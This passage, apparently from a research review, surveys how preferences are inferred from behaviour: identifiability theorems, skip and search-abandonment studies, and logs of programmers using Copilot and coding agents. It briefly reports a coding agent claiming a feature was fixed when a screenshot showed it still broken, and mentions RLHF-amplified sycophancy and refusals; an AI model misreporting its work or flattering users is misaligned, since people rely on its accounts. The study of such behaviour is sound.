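In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this mirror image is part of a general problem. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including their reasoning and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. They prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can pick a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Observing the person in more situations won't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

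Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. One might hope that this would rule out silly explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the reverse. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. All of these pairs fit the behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
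|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| The reverse of the true planner | The true reward function with every sign changed |

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The top three pairs need only a few lines more than that program, so they are among the simplest possible explanations. A true account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, psychologists have found that people offer more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant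 number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include the size of that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the true account is longer with examples, but they do not prove it. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. They reply that any reasonable language can express the silly pairs briefly. The mirror-image pair is harder to dismiss, because its length differs from that of the true account by only a couple of minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think a user likes what they seem to like rather than the opposite.

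Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker hand in which Alice holds three kings and two tens, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches the bet and the players show their cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action because each comes with a different belief. In practice we would watch how Alice behaves on other occasions, such as when she knows what Bob is holding. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would interpret those occasions using assumptions about people that we hadn't learned from watching Alice.

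They call these "normative assumptions". One example is that people generally dislike having their time wasted. The theorem applies to an observer who makes no such assumptions, and every software company can make some, so it is no reason to stop inferring preferences from behaviour. But at least one assumption about people has to come from outside the log. Designers who can't say which assumption they are making have probably adopted the noisy-rational formula by default.

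### Learning or modelling people's mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who attributed the behaviour to a bias towards short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

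They trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested this by simulating 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, moving around small grids with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The table shows how much reward someone would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Its last column shows how often each method correctly predicted the moves of a perfect chooser after the walls had changed.

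| Method | Average reward | Reward, perfect chooser | Reward, noisy chooser | Moves predicted, perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Assumes noisy-rational choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Learns the planner, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
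| Learns the planner with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The bottom row of the table shows the theorem in practice. The network that made no assumption about how well people choose predicted their moves better than any other method listed, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. A company that judged user models only by how well they predicted the next action would have picked this one.

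Based on the table, assuming some noise also seems safer. Treating a perfect chooser as noisy lost about a quarter of the available reward, whereas treating a noisy chooser as perfect lost nearly all of it. The researchers were not enthusiastic about learning the planner, because neural networks plan imprecisely. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the perfect chooser's score rose to 98.1 percent, but the noisy chooser's score was only 8.7 percent. Exact planning therefore did not make up for an unrealistic assumption about how people choose. All of the people in these experiments were simulated, and real people may plan differently from one task to the next.

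Another approach is to build particular mistakes into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They represented temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the person's bias towards the present. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the 100 dollars. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one, but changes their mind 30 days later, when the smaller one is available immediately.

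In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which goes past a donut store, and ends up eating donuts. Beth has the same tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. A noisy-rational model would have to treat part of each walk as random error. Evans and colleagues' model can infer that both women would rather eat at the café, and that Alice failed to foresee the temptation. It also allows for false beliefs. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

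Allowing for temptation can reverse the conclusion suggested by counting visits. In one test, someone ate at the donut store twice and at the café once, taking the long way round. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, while a version without temptation inferred that they preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent chose the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is hardly distinguishable from an even split, so it only weakly supports the model's answer, but it does show that people don't simply count visits. When other participants wrote explanations of a single walk without knowing what the walker knew, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences as well as temptation. This suggests that a system should still consider several explanations after seeing only one walk.

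When we already know someone's motive, we can sometimes use their behaviour to infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. This let Anderson and colleagues infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affects their chances. A software company could similarly study tasks with an obvious goal, such as cancelling a subscription, to find out which buttons its users misunderstand.

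Two papers from 2026 relax the standard formula in other ways. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model on the results. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison, but the paper varies β with the context so that comparisons probably affected by a bias count for less. This limits the effect of a biased choice, though it can't recover what the person would have chosen without the bias.

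*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like or how something works, such as new users of an assistant. If all we know is that such a person's choices eventually become about as good as the best available, we can infer their favourite action in each state but not how they rank the others. Someone who always ends up choosing the formal draft may find the friendly one nearly as good or may hate it. If people instead follow the noisy-rational formula, we can infer the rest, because they choose inferior options at rates that depend on how good those options are. However, the paper notes that a learner would already have to know the value of every action to follow the formula perfectly, and someone who is still learning does not.

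### How much ambiguity a decision can tolerate

Some ambiguities don't need to be resolved. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) propose a test based on how the system will use its conclusions. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision, the ambiguity between them is harmless for that decision.

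The user who deletes 90 percent of certain paragraphs may be careful with a mild dislike or careless with a strong one. The assistant doesn't need to know which to decide whether to include another such paragraph, since in both cases the user would rather not have it. The difference matters if removing the paragraph would take a minute. If the user may have confused two icons, even whether to include the paragraph is in doubt. Similarly, whether a user wanted their own words or was glad to be rid of the assistant's makes no difference until the company changes what happens after a deletion.

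Inverse reinforcement learning can be useful despite its theoretical limits. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Many different reward functions would presumably have fitted those trips, but most would probably have led to similar advice, because the service recommends routes on much the same roads that people were already using.

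*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes the same practical approach to situations where one party acts and another responds. It aims for a reward function that predicts roughly the same responses, rather than the responder's exact reward function. Even this isn't always possible, because in some games the error stays above a certain level whatever the first party does.

Any model of how people choose will also be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They therefore derive exact conditions for how far a person can depart from the standard models before conclusions about their preferences become faulty. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which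 an inaccurate model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards and a more accurate model reduced them.

With two options, a designer using the noisy-rational formula can get the size of β wrong and still identify the user's favourite. For example, a designer who assumes β is 1 when it is actually 4 will misjudge only how strong the preference is. The inferred order reverses only if the designer gets the sign of β wrong.

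With more options, the formula can get the order wrong even if nobody chooses perversely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent of the time, and c to b 64 percent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because b would have to score higher than d, d higher than c, and c higher than b. On average, people's choices favour a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting scores are higher on average for c and d.

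A user with several motives could easily produce a circle like this. They might choose b over d for its tone when writing to a client, d over c for its brevity when short of time, and c over b for its accuracy when preparing a report for the board. Each choice makes sense, but a single score for each response has to combine tone, brevity and accuracy.

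## Finding the motives behind skipping and closing

A log can record that a user passed over one thing for another, but not why. Researchers have looked for motives by questioning people as they act, interviewing them at length, and watching them do set tasks in a laboratory. Much of this work concerns skipping songs and leaving pages of search results. People sometimes do these things out of dislike, but they also skip songs because they are browsing and leave search results because they have found what they wanted.

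### What a log of skips can show

Lamere (2014), in *The Skip*, analysed several billion plays on Spotify. Listeners skipped 24 percent of songs within five seconds, 35 percent within thirty seconds and almost 49 percent before the end. They skipped more on phones (51 percent of songs) than on desktop computers (40 percent), and more at weekends than on weekdays. They skipped least at times when people are usually asleep or at work.

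Lamere attributed these differences to attention. People with free time and a phone in their hand choose their music song by song, while people at work leave it playing. Songs with strong hooks had high skip rates and ambient music had low ones, perhaps because the hooks that make a song a hit also distract people who are trying to write or study.

Listeners skipped about 46 percent of songs when playing an album they had picked themselves, and about 55 percent on artist radio, where an algorithm picks the songs. The gap would probably be wider if people skipped mainly out of dislike. Lamere thought many people skipped because it was the easiest way to browse. Skipping a song on a record player meant walking across the room and moving the needle, so anyone who did it probably disliked the song. Skipping now takes one tap and people do it for many other reasons, so each skip is weaker evidence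 of dislike. Deletions are also weaker evidence of dislike when users often delete paragraphs they are happy with.

Logs cover millions of people doing what they normally do, which no other method can match. But the results depend on how the analyst defines the action. Lamere counted every song that didn't reach its end as a skip, whatever the reason, so searching for a different song counted as skipping the current one. Averages can mislead too. One reader of the post described quickly skipping four songs to find the right one, then listening for 15 minutes. That is a skip rate of about 50 percent, though the reader thought of the four skips as a single act of choosing.

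A log rarely shows for certain why people act as they do. Skipping fell steadily with age but rose again among people in their late forties and early fifties. Perhaps they have more free time than parents of small children, or perhaps, as one of Lamere's colleagues suggested, their teenagers were using their accounts. If teenagers were doing the skipping, the skips aren't evidence of the account holder's taste.

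The order of skips helps a little. Meggetto and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, describe four kinds of listening session, in which people listen throughout, skip throughout, listen and then skip, or skip and then listen. Someone who skips five songs and plays the sixth to the end was probably searching for something like the sixth. They also note that people skip songs they like because they heard them recently, and Deezer, another streaming service, has modelled how interest in a song changes with repeated listening. But their paper is mostly about predicting whether a listener will skip, rather than explaining why. The best predictors came from the listener's own behaviour, such as the action that had started the song playing, and a model can use these to predict skips well without distinguishing boredom from dislike.

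### Asking people what they came for

For *Jointly Leveraging Intent and Interaction Signals to Predict User Satisfaction* (2019), Mehrotra, Lalmas and colleagues interviewed twelve Spotify users, one at a time, about why they used the app's home screen. Interviews can turn up motives that nobody at the company had thought of, but twelve people are too few to show how common each motive is. The researchers therefore turned the answers into a list and used it in a survey inside the app, which also asked a large sample of users how satisfied they were. The list included finding background music, discovering something new to play now, and saving music for later. It also included an option for people who were on the home screen only because the app opens there.

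Listeners who wanted to discover new music tended to play fewer songs, and for less time, while those exploring an artist or album in depth played songs for longer. A short session is therefore a weaker sign of dissatisfaction if the listener was looking for something new. Mehrotra and colleagues could predict satisfaction more accurately from behaviour and stated intentions together than from behaviour alone.

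In *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (2023), Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with just over a million users. In their example, someone who watches a few trailers and leaves without playing a film may have been choosing something for the family to watch that evening, even though the visit looks like a failure.

Intent had a weaker effect on Videoland. Knowing why people had come clearly helped only to identify very dissatisfied users, who gave the lowest of five ratings. It made no difference when predicting who would give one of the top two ratings, and the basic model was right about 81 percent of the time with or without it. But both versions got that score by classing almost everyone as satisfied, so this was a poor test of whether intent matters.

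The timing of the questions may also have weakened the effect. Spotify questioned people when they returned to the home screen from another page. Videoland questioned them after seven seconds on the home page, so many users were rating a visit that had barely begun.

A survey at the moment of use reaches people before they forget their reasons, but only a few of them answer (4.5 percent on Spotify and 3 percent on Videoland). Asking can also change what people do. Videoland's survey listed adding something to a watchlist as one of the reasons, and people who saw the list added an average of 0.09 items per session, compared with 0.03 for all sessions. Bénédict and colleagues suggest that people who use watchlists may be more willing to answer surveys, or that some respondents learned about the watchlist button from the survey.

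### Leaving because the page answered the question

Many people leave a search results page without clicking because it has already told them what they wanted to know. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, at a time when search companies had been treating a search without a click as a failure. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" needs only the exchange rate at the top of the page, but someone looking for free ringtones has to click to download one.

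The three researchers, who worked at Google, sampled searches that the user had followed with neither a click nor another search for 24 hours. For each one they judged whether an ideal results page could have met the need:

| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits, because the researchers could only guess what each person wanted. When they checked the pages Google had shown, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70 percent of these answerable searches on phones and 56 percent on computers. The rest may well have been failures.

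Other researchers asked people why they were leaving. In *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), Diriye and colleagues asked them as they left. Many people left because they were satisfied, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In *Why Searchers Switch*, Guo, White and colleagues studied people who left for a rival search engine. Some were unhappy with the results, but others wanted to verify an answer or had switched by accident.

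In a laboratory, researchers know what people are looking for because they set the task. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues had 60 people use phones to look up things such as a celebrity's hair colour or a recent sports score, and rate their satisfaction after each task. A program then classified abandonments as good or bad using people's swipes, what was visible on their screens, and their other searches in the session. It was right 75 percent of the time, a modest improvement on the 68 percent it would have scored by calling every abandonment bad.

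The total time people spent on the results page had no clear relationship with their satisfaction. They tended to be more satisfied if they spent longer on a direct answer, and less satisfied if they scrolled through more of the ordinary results. Two other projects used different clues. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) used the person's earlier abandoned searches, and Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) used raw mouse movements.

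Williams and colleagues chose tasks that people could complete from the results page alone, so their experiment can't measure how often good abandonment happens in ordinary life. It also couldn't capture motives unrelated to the search, such as stopping because a bus has arrived, since these don't arise in a laboratory.

### How AI summaries changed leaving and clicking

Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries at the top of some results pages, in 2024. In July 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* drew attention to how people responded to them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes Pew's data more fully, covering 900 American adults and 68,879 different searches from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary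 and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with a summary and 16 percent without. Only about 1 percent of visits led to a click on a source cited in the summary.

PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google called the method flawed and the sample of searches "skewed". Summaries appear more often for some searches, such as long ones and questions, but Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences remained after they allowed for this and for individual users' habits. They accept that their data can't show the summaries caused the differences. They retrieved the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

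The extra departures aren't clear evidence of good abandonment. Pew counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, which would include switching to another app to answer a message. The link between summaries and ended sessions was also much weaker for searches that began with a question word, though these seem to be the searches a summary is best suited to answer. Perhaps Google was already answering many of these questions at the top of the page, since people who asked them tended to leave more often even without a summary. Pew's data don't include people's reasons for leaving, so they don't show whether someone got a good answer, gave up, or believed a wrong one.

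Microsoft has tried to separate the first two groups. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched video recordings of whole search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They thought 53 percent of 1,895 abandoned searches had succeeded and 6.5 percent of 5,009 searches with a click had failed. The sample overrepresented difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for all searches. The judges also never spoke to the searchers, and they may have counted someone who left with a wrong answer as a success.

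The researchers used these judgments to train a program that looks at scrolling, time on the page and rewording of the search. For abandoned searches, its average accuracy across successes and failures was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 45 percent for an earlier rule. Though imperfect, the program changed how Microsoft interpreted some experiments. In one, a new way of ranking results increased clicks but reduced the program's estimate of good abandonment. Judged by clicks alone, the new ranking would have seemed a clear improvement, but some users may have been clicking for an answer they used to get from the results page.

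Reading time is also harder to interpret after an AI summary. Researchers usually treat more than 30 seconds on a clicked page as a sign that the page was useful. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that someone who reads for that long may have found that the summary left out what they needed, or may have been satisfied with it and become curious about a related subject. The researchers collected 6,589 satisfaction ratings through a pop-up under the summaries on a commercial search engine. They then had a language model interpret each action using the search, the summary and the text of any page the user opened. This approach predicted the ratings better than the other methods they tested, including ones that used only the behaviour or only the text.

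A page's layout can give people a reason to close parts of it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes users of Asta, an AI tool for researchers, who closed a section of a report and then reopened it. Each section has a short summary that is visible only while the section is closed, so they presumably closed it to read the summary.

### Skipping in order to train the feed

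Many users know that software learns from their actions, and some try to influence what it learns. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, where people post about subjects such as fashion and travel. Twenty said they ignored or swiped past posts on purpose to influence what they would see next. For the same reason, 19 ran searches, 14 clicked on posts, 12 stopped using a platform for a while or moved to another, and four lingered on posts.

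Their explanations often differ from what a designer would guess from the log:

| Action | Obvious reading | What the participant said |
|---|---|---|
| Swiping past a post without pressing "Not interested" | Mild dislike | Pressing the button might keep the post from people who need it |
| Watching snowboarding videos for longer than badminton videos | Prefers snowboarding | Already gets badminton and wants the feed to pick up a new interest |
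| Staying away from the app | Losing interest in it | Waiting for a flood of videos about AI to subside |
| Searching for a new subject | Needs information about it | Trying to override a repetitive feed |

Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", but under the definitions used here, a skip meant to tell the system something is explicit feedback, even though it looks the same in the log as another user's reflexive skip. Deliberate skips can also be misleading about taste. The paper opens with a design student who skips videos she usually enjoys because she wants more variety. A system that treated those skips as dislike would wrongly infer that she doesn't enjoy such videos.

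Interviews can reveal that people do such things, but not how common it is, especially when 25 of the 34 participants were aged 18 to 25 and other participants had referred some of them. People may also give tidier reasons afterwards than they had at the time.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. The researchers built a music player and told some participants that its recommendations depended mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that they depended mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half of the participants also said they try to steer recommendations on real platforms, and some reported ignoring things they liked to avoid getting too much of them. A company that explains how its recommendations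 work may therefore change the meaning of the actions it relies on.

### Watching a video and still not wanting it

Long viewing is ambiguous too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analyses KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that records how long people watched each video and whether they pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report". The analysis covers 7,601 people who used one of these buttons at least once in a month in 2022. On average, they watched much the same proportion of a video's length whether or not they flagged it. They skipped many of the flagged videos almost at once and watched many others to the end, and did the same with the videos they didn't flag.

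On a second viewing, people who flagged a video for the first time watched it for 10.7 seconds on average, while those who flagged it on neither viewing watched for 10.5 seconds. The researchers suggest that people may examine unwanted videos more carefully before reporting them, but the two averages are almost equal, so the longer viewing needs some other explanation. They also propose using very short viewing as an early sign of unwanted content, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that people abandoned plenty of videos just as quickly without objecting to them.

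Flags are a clearer sign than viewing time, but they are rare. About 71 percent of people in the original data never flagged anything. Even among these users, who were the more active minority, more than 95 percent flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. Flagging takes several taps, so most people who dislike a video probably just skip it. A missing flag is therefore very weak evidence that someone was happy with what they saw.

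Users also have little reason to press a button that doesn't do much. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback options with more than 22,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of these recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" prevented 12 percent, and "Not interested" prevented 11 percent.

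YouTube replied that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. Even explicit feedback can be ambiguous, because a person who presses "Not interested" may be tired of one video, one channel or an entire subject. One person Li and colleagues interviewed began using the equivalent button less because it removed closely related posts but somewhat related ones kept appearing. Another didn't bother with it because they found that swiping past a post worked well enough.

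## Finding the motives behind rejecting, deleting, regenerating and interrupting

Someone using an AI assistant can keep half of a response, delete the text a day later, ask for another version, or stop the assistant before it finishes. Most research on why people do these things has studied programmers, whose tools record every suggestion and every changed line. Programmers' motives may not all apply to people writing emails or reports. For example, a programmer may delete code because it failed when run, but someone who deletes a paragraph seldom has such a clear reason.

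### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

GitHub's Copilot began as an autocomplete tool. When a programmer paused, it displayed code in grey, which the programmer accepted by pressing a key or rejected by typing something else. In *Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) investigated what programmers were doing at those moments. They gave 21 programmers a task lasting up to 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session, split into short segments at each logged event, and chose one of 12 labels for each segment.

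The programmers accepted 34 percent of about 1,000 suggestions, but the rate depended heavily on what they were doing while the suggestion was on the screen:

| What the programmer was doing | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Putting off checking the suggestion until later | 98% |
| Checking the suggestion | 80% |
| Debugging or testing code | 23% |
| Thinking about what to write next | 12% |
| Writing instructions for Copilot | 11% |
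| Writing new code | 7% |

The suggestions with the low rates at the bottom weren't necessarily worse, because Copilot logged a rejection whenever someone typed anything that differed from its suggestion, and people writing new code often kept typing without checking. Copilot made 234 suggestions while people were writing instructions for it, usually as comments in the code, and they accepted only 25. The other 209 account for roughly 30 percent of all the rejections. A system that learned from these rejections would treat them as judgments of the suggested code, though the programmers may only have wanted to finish writing their instructions.

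People also accepted suggestions they hadn't yet judged, and labelled 61 stretches as accepting something with a plan to check it later. (The 98 percent in the table is therefore true almost by definition.) Some wanted to see the code with syntax highlighting, which Copilot's grey text lacked. Others were receiving a program one line at a time and couldn't evaluate a line until they had seen the next few. In one case, a suggested line called a function that Copilot didn't write until later. Participants later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18 percent of those they checked first.

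Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. This would catch people who accept code to read it and then delete it, but it would misjudge people who accept code to take it apart.

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, mostly academics, talk through their work as they used Copilot. Programmers who knew what to write used it to type faster, while those who were unsure how to proceed used it to look for ideas. The researchers call the first use acceleration and the second exploration.

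In acceleration mode, people compared each suggestion with the code they already had in mind. One participant immediately rejected a solution that used a loop because they strongly preferred recursion, in which a function calls itself. The rejection revealed their preference without indicating whether the code worked.

In exploration, programmers knowingly accepted code that wasn't right. One took a block of 40 lines because it was "close enough to what I want that I can modify it". Another accepted 15 lines for their structure, kept that, and quickly deleted most of the contents, so little of the suggestion would have remained ten minutes later. A company that trains models on users' modifications, as GitHub does, could mistake such a useful starting point for a poor suggestion.

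How people got a suggestion is a clue to which mode they were in. Written comments accounted for 57 percent of prompts in exploration but 13 percent in acceleration, when most suggestions appeared as people typed. A system could therefore reasonably guess the mode before the programmer accepts or rejects anything. The percentages are rough, though, because the study was small and the researchers designed some of the tasks to produce one mode or the other.

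### Deleting code that an agent wrote

Many programmers have since moved from autocomplete to agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves and may write hundreds of lines before anyone reads them. These programmers often make the important decision at the end, when they choose what to commit (save to the project's permanent history).

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who worked on public projects and had agreed to share their logs. They replayed each agent's edits in order and compared the result with the code the programmer committed. By September 2026, 59 percent of the lines that agents wrote had reached a commit. People had deleted about 30 percent, and agents had overwritten about 8 percent themselves. Agents typically overwrote lines after a user objected and told them to redo the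 work, so some of this overwriting also reflected a user's judgment.

In the first release of the data, in April, only 44 percent of agents' lines had survived. But the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases and the mix of agents changed, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from agents writing better code.

A programmer who deletes a line may only be moving it to another file. To find out how often this happens, the researchers examined 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In four it came back almost unchanged, and in another four the committed code somewhat resembled it. Moving code therefore explains few of the deletions, but this check doesn't show why people removed the other 92 pieces. They may have been faulty code, correct code for a plan that the user had dropped, or temporary code for testing.

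Two sessions from the data show the difference between a fault and a changed plan. In one, an agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. In the other, a user who had wanted to hide one of a program's commands decided partway through to remove it instead. Any code for hiding the command was then useless, even if it worked.

The labels in SWE-chat don't consistently separate these motives. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify users' messages and found that users pushed back after roughly 46 percent of prompts. But the "correction" category covers both telling an agent that it changed the wrong file and telling it to do something else instead. The model's category also matched the researchers' in only 67 of 100 test cases. We therefore can't use the 46 percent figure to determine how often the agent was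 at fault.

Other labels suggest changed plans are the less common cause. A language model labeled the user as mainly changing their mind in about 5 percent of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8 percent of the rest. These figures probably miss many people who changed their plans only once, because the label describes a session's dominant pattern.

Changes to the surrounding code might be a better guide to why a programmer deleted an agent's code. Suppose an agent writes a function that exports reports as PDFs. If the programmer deletes it and commits another function that does the same job, they probably found the agent's version faulty or disliked how it was written. If they also delete the export button and the instructions for using it, they have probably dropped the feature. SWE-chat contains the edits and commits that researchers would need to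 test this idea.

People also delete things that have served their purpose. Several of Barke and colleagues' participants removed the comments they had written for Copilot once they had the code they wanted. One explained that the comments added no value because it was obvious what the code did. A user might likewise delete a temporary test script written by an agent, even though it worked as intended.

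The SWE-chat data leave out some of the most complete rejections. The logging tool saves a session when the programmer commits code, so a session may never be saved if the programmer throws away everything the agent did. The true survival rate is therefore probably lower than 59 percent.

Keeping code is also ambiguous. Users kept 65 percent of the agent's lines when the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, and 56 percent when they and the agent both contributed. The agent may have done better work in the first group, or users may have checked its work less carefully. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Few users would knowingly keep a security weakness, so some of this code probably survived because nobody examined it closely.

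### Asking for another version

There is very little direct evidence about why people press the regenerate button. Researchers have studied what people type when a response disappoints them and how programmers compare several suggestions, but neither behavior is quite the same as regenerating a response.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked people to look through their past month of ChatGPT conversations and submit responses that had disappointed them. After removing unreliable entries, they had 377 responses from 94 people, all written by GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Participants could name more than one fault in a response and rated how dissatisfied they were with each, from 1 to 10:

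| What was wrong | Share of complaints | Average dissatisfaction | How people tended to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 32% | 5.6 | Gave more specific instructions |
| Too general or unoriginal | 21% | 5.1 | Gave more specific instructions |
| Poor format, length or tone | 20% | 6.1 | Gave more specific instructions |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 16% | 6.5 | Pointed out or corrected the error |
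| Refused to answer | 5% | 6.4 | Often did nothing further |
| Gave no clear reasoning | 5% | 4.8 | Often did nothing further |

The remaining four complaints concerned harmful or biased content, which people also often left unanswered.

How a user asks again can indicate what was wrong with the response. A user who supplies the right date is probably objecting to an inaccuracy, while one who asks for a shorter version is objecting to the length. Retrying without comment doesn't show what the user objected to.

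Plain retries, in which people repeated their request or asked for "more" or "another", were also uncommon, making up only 9 percent of the reactions that Kim and colleagues recorded. In 34 percent, people did nothing more about the problem, so not retrying is weak evidence that someone was satisfied. Retries made up 14.5 percent of reactions among people who said they knew little about language models and 6 percent among those who said they knew a lot. Perhaps the first group didn't know what else to try, in which case a retry reflects the user's experience with language models as much as the response.

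Because the study covered only disappointing responses, it can't show how often people ask for another version of something they like. Bayes' rule requires both rates. Suppose users dislike 30 percent of responses, as in the earlier example with the deleted paragraph, and retry 9 percent of those. A retry then raises the chance of dislike from 30 to only 44 percent if they also retry 5 percent of the responses they like, but to 79 percent if they retry just 1 percent of them. The 5 and 1 percent are invented, because nobody seems to have published the real figure.

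The best evidence that people retry in order to compare comes from a study of Copilot users by Barke and colleagues. Copilot had a separate pane showing up to ten suggestions for the same piece of code. Some participants opened it because the first suggestion wasn't what they wanted. Others wanted to see the range of possible solutions, or combined parts of several. One participant, using an unfamiliar networking library, saw that the suggestions all called the same method, then went back and accepted the first suggestion in the main window. In a log, this request for alternatives would look like dissatisfaction, but the alternatives had made the participant more confident.

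Four participants tried to get a different suggestion by turning Copilot's code into a comment, which stops it from running, and waiting for Copilot to write something else. This looked more like deletion than a request for new code. Many participants wrongly believed that Copilot couldn't see code inside a comment, so an observer would again need to know what people believed to understand what they did.

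Comparing versions may be even more common with image generators, some of which make several pictures for each request. Recording whether people go back to an earlier version after asking for a new one would be useful. Someone who generates five pictures and downloads the second was presumably comparing them, or at least didn't dislike the second as much as the retries suggest.

### Interrupting an agent

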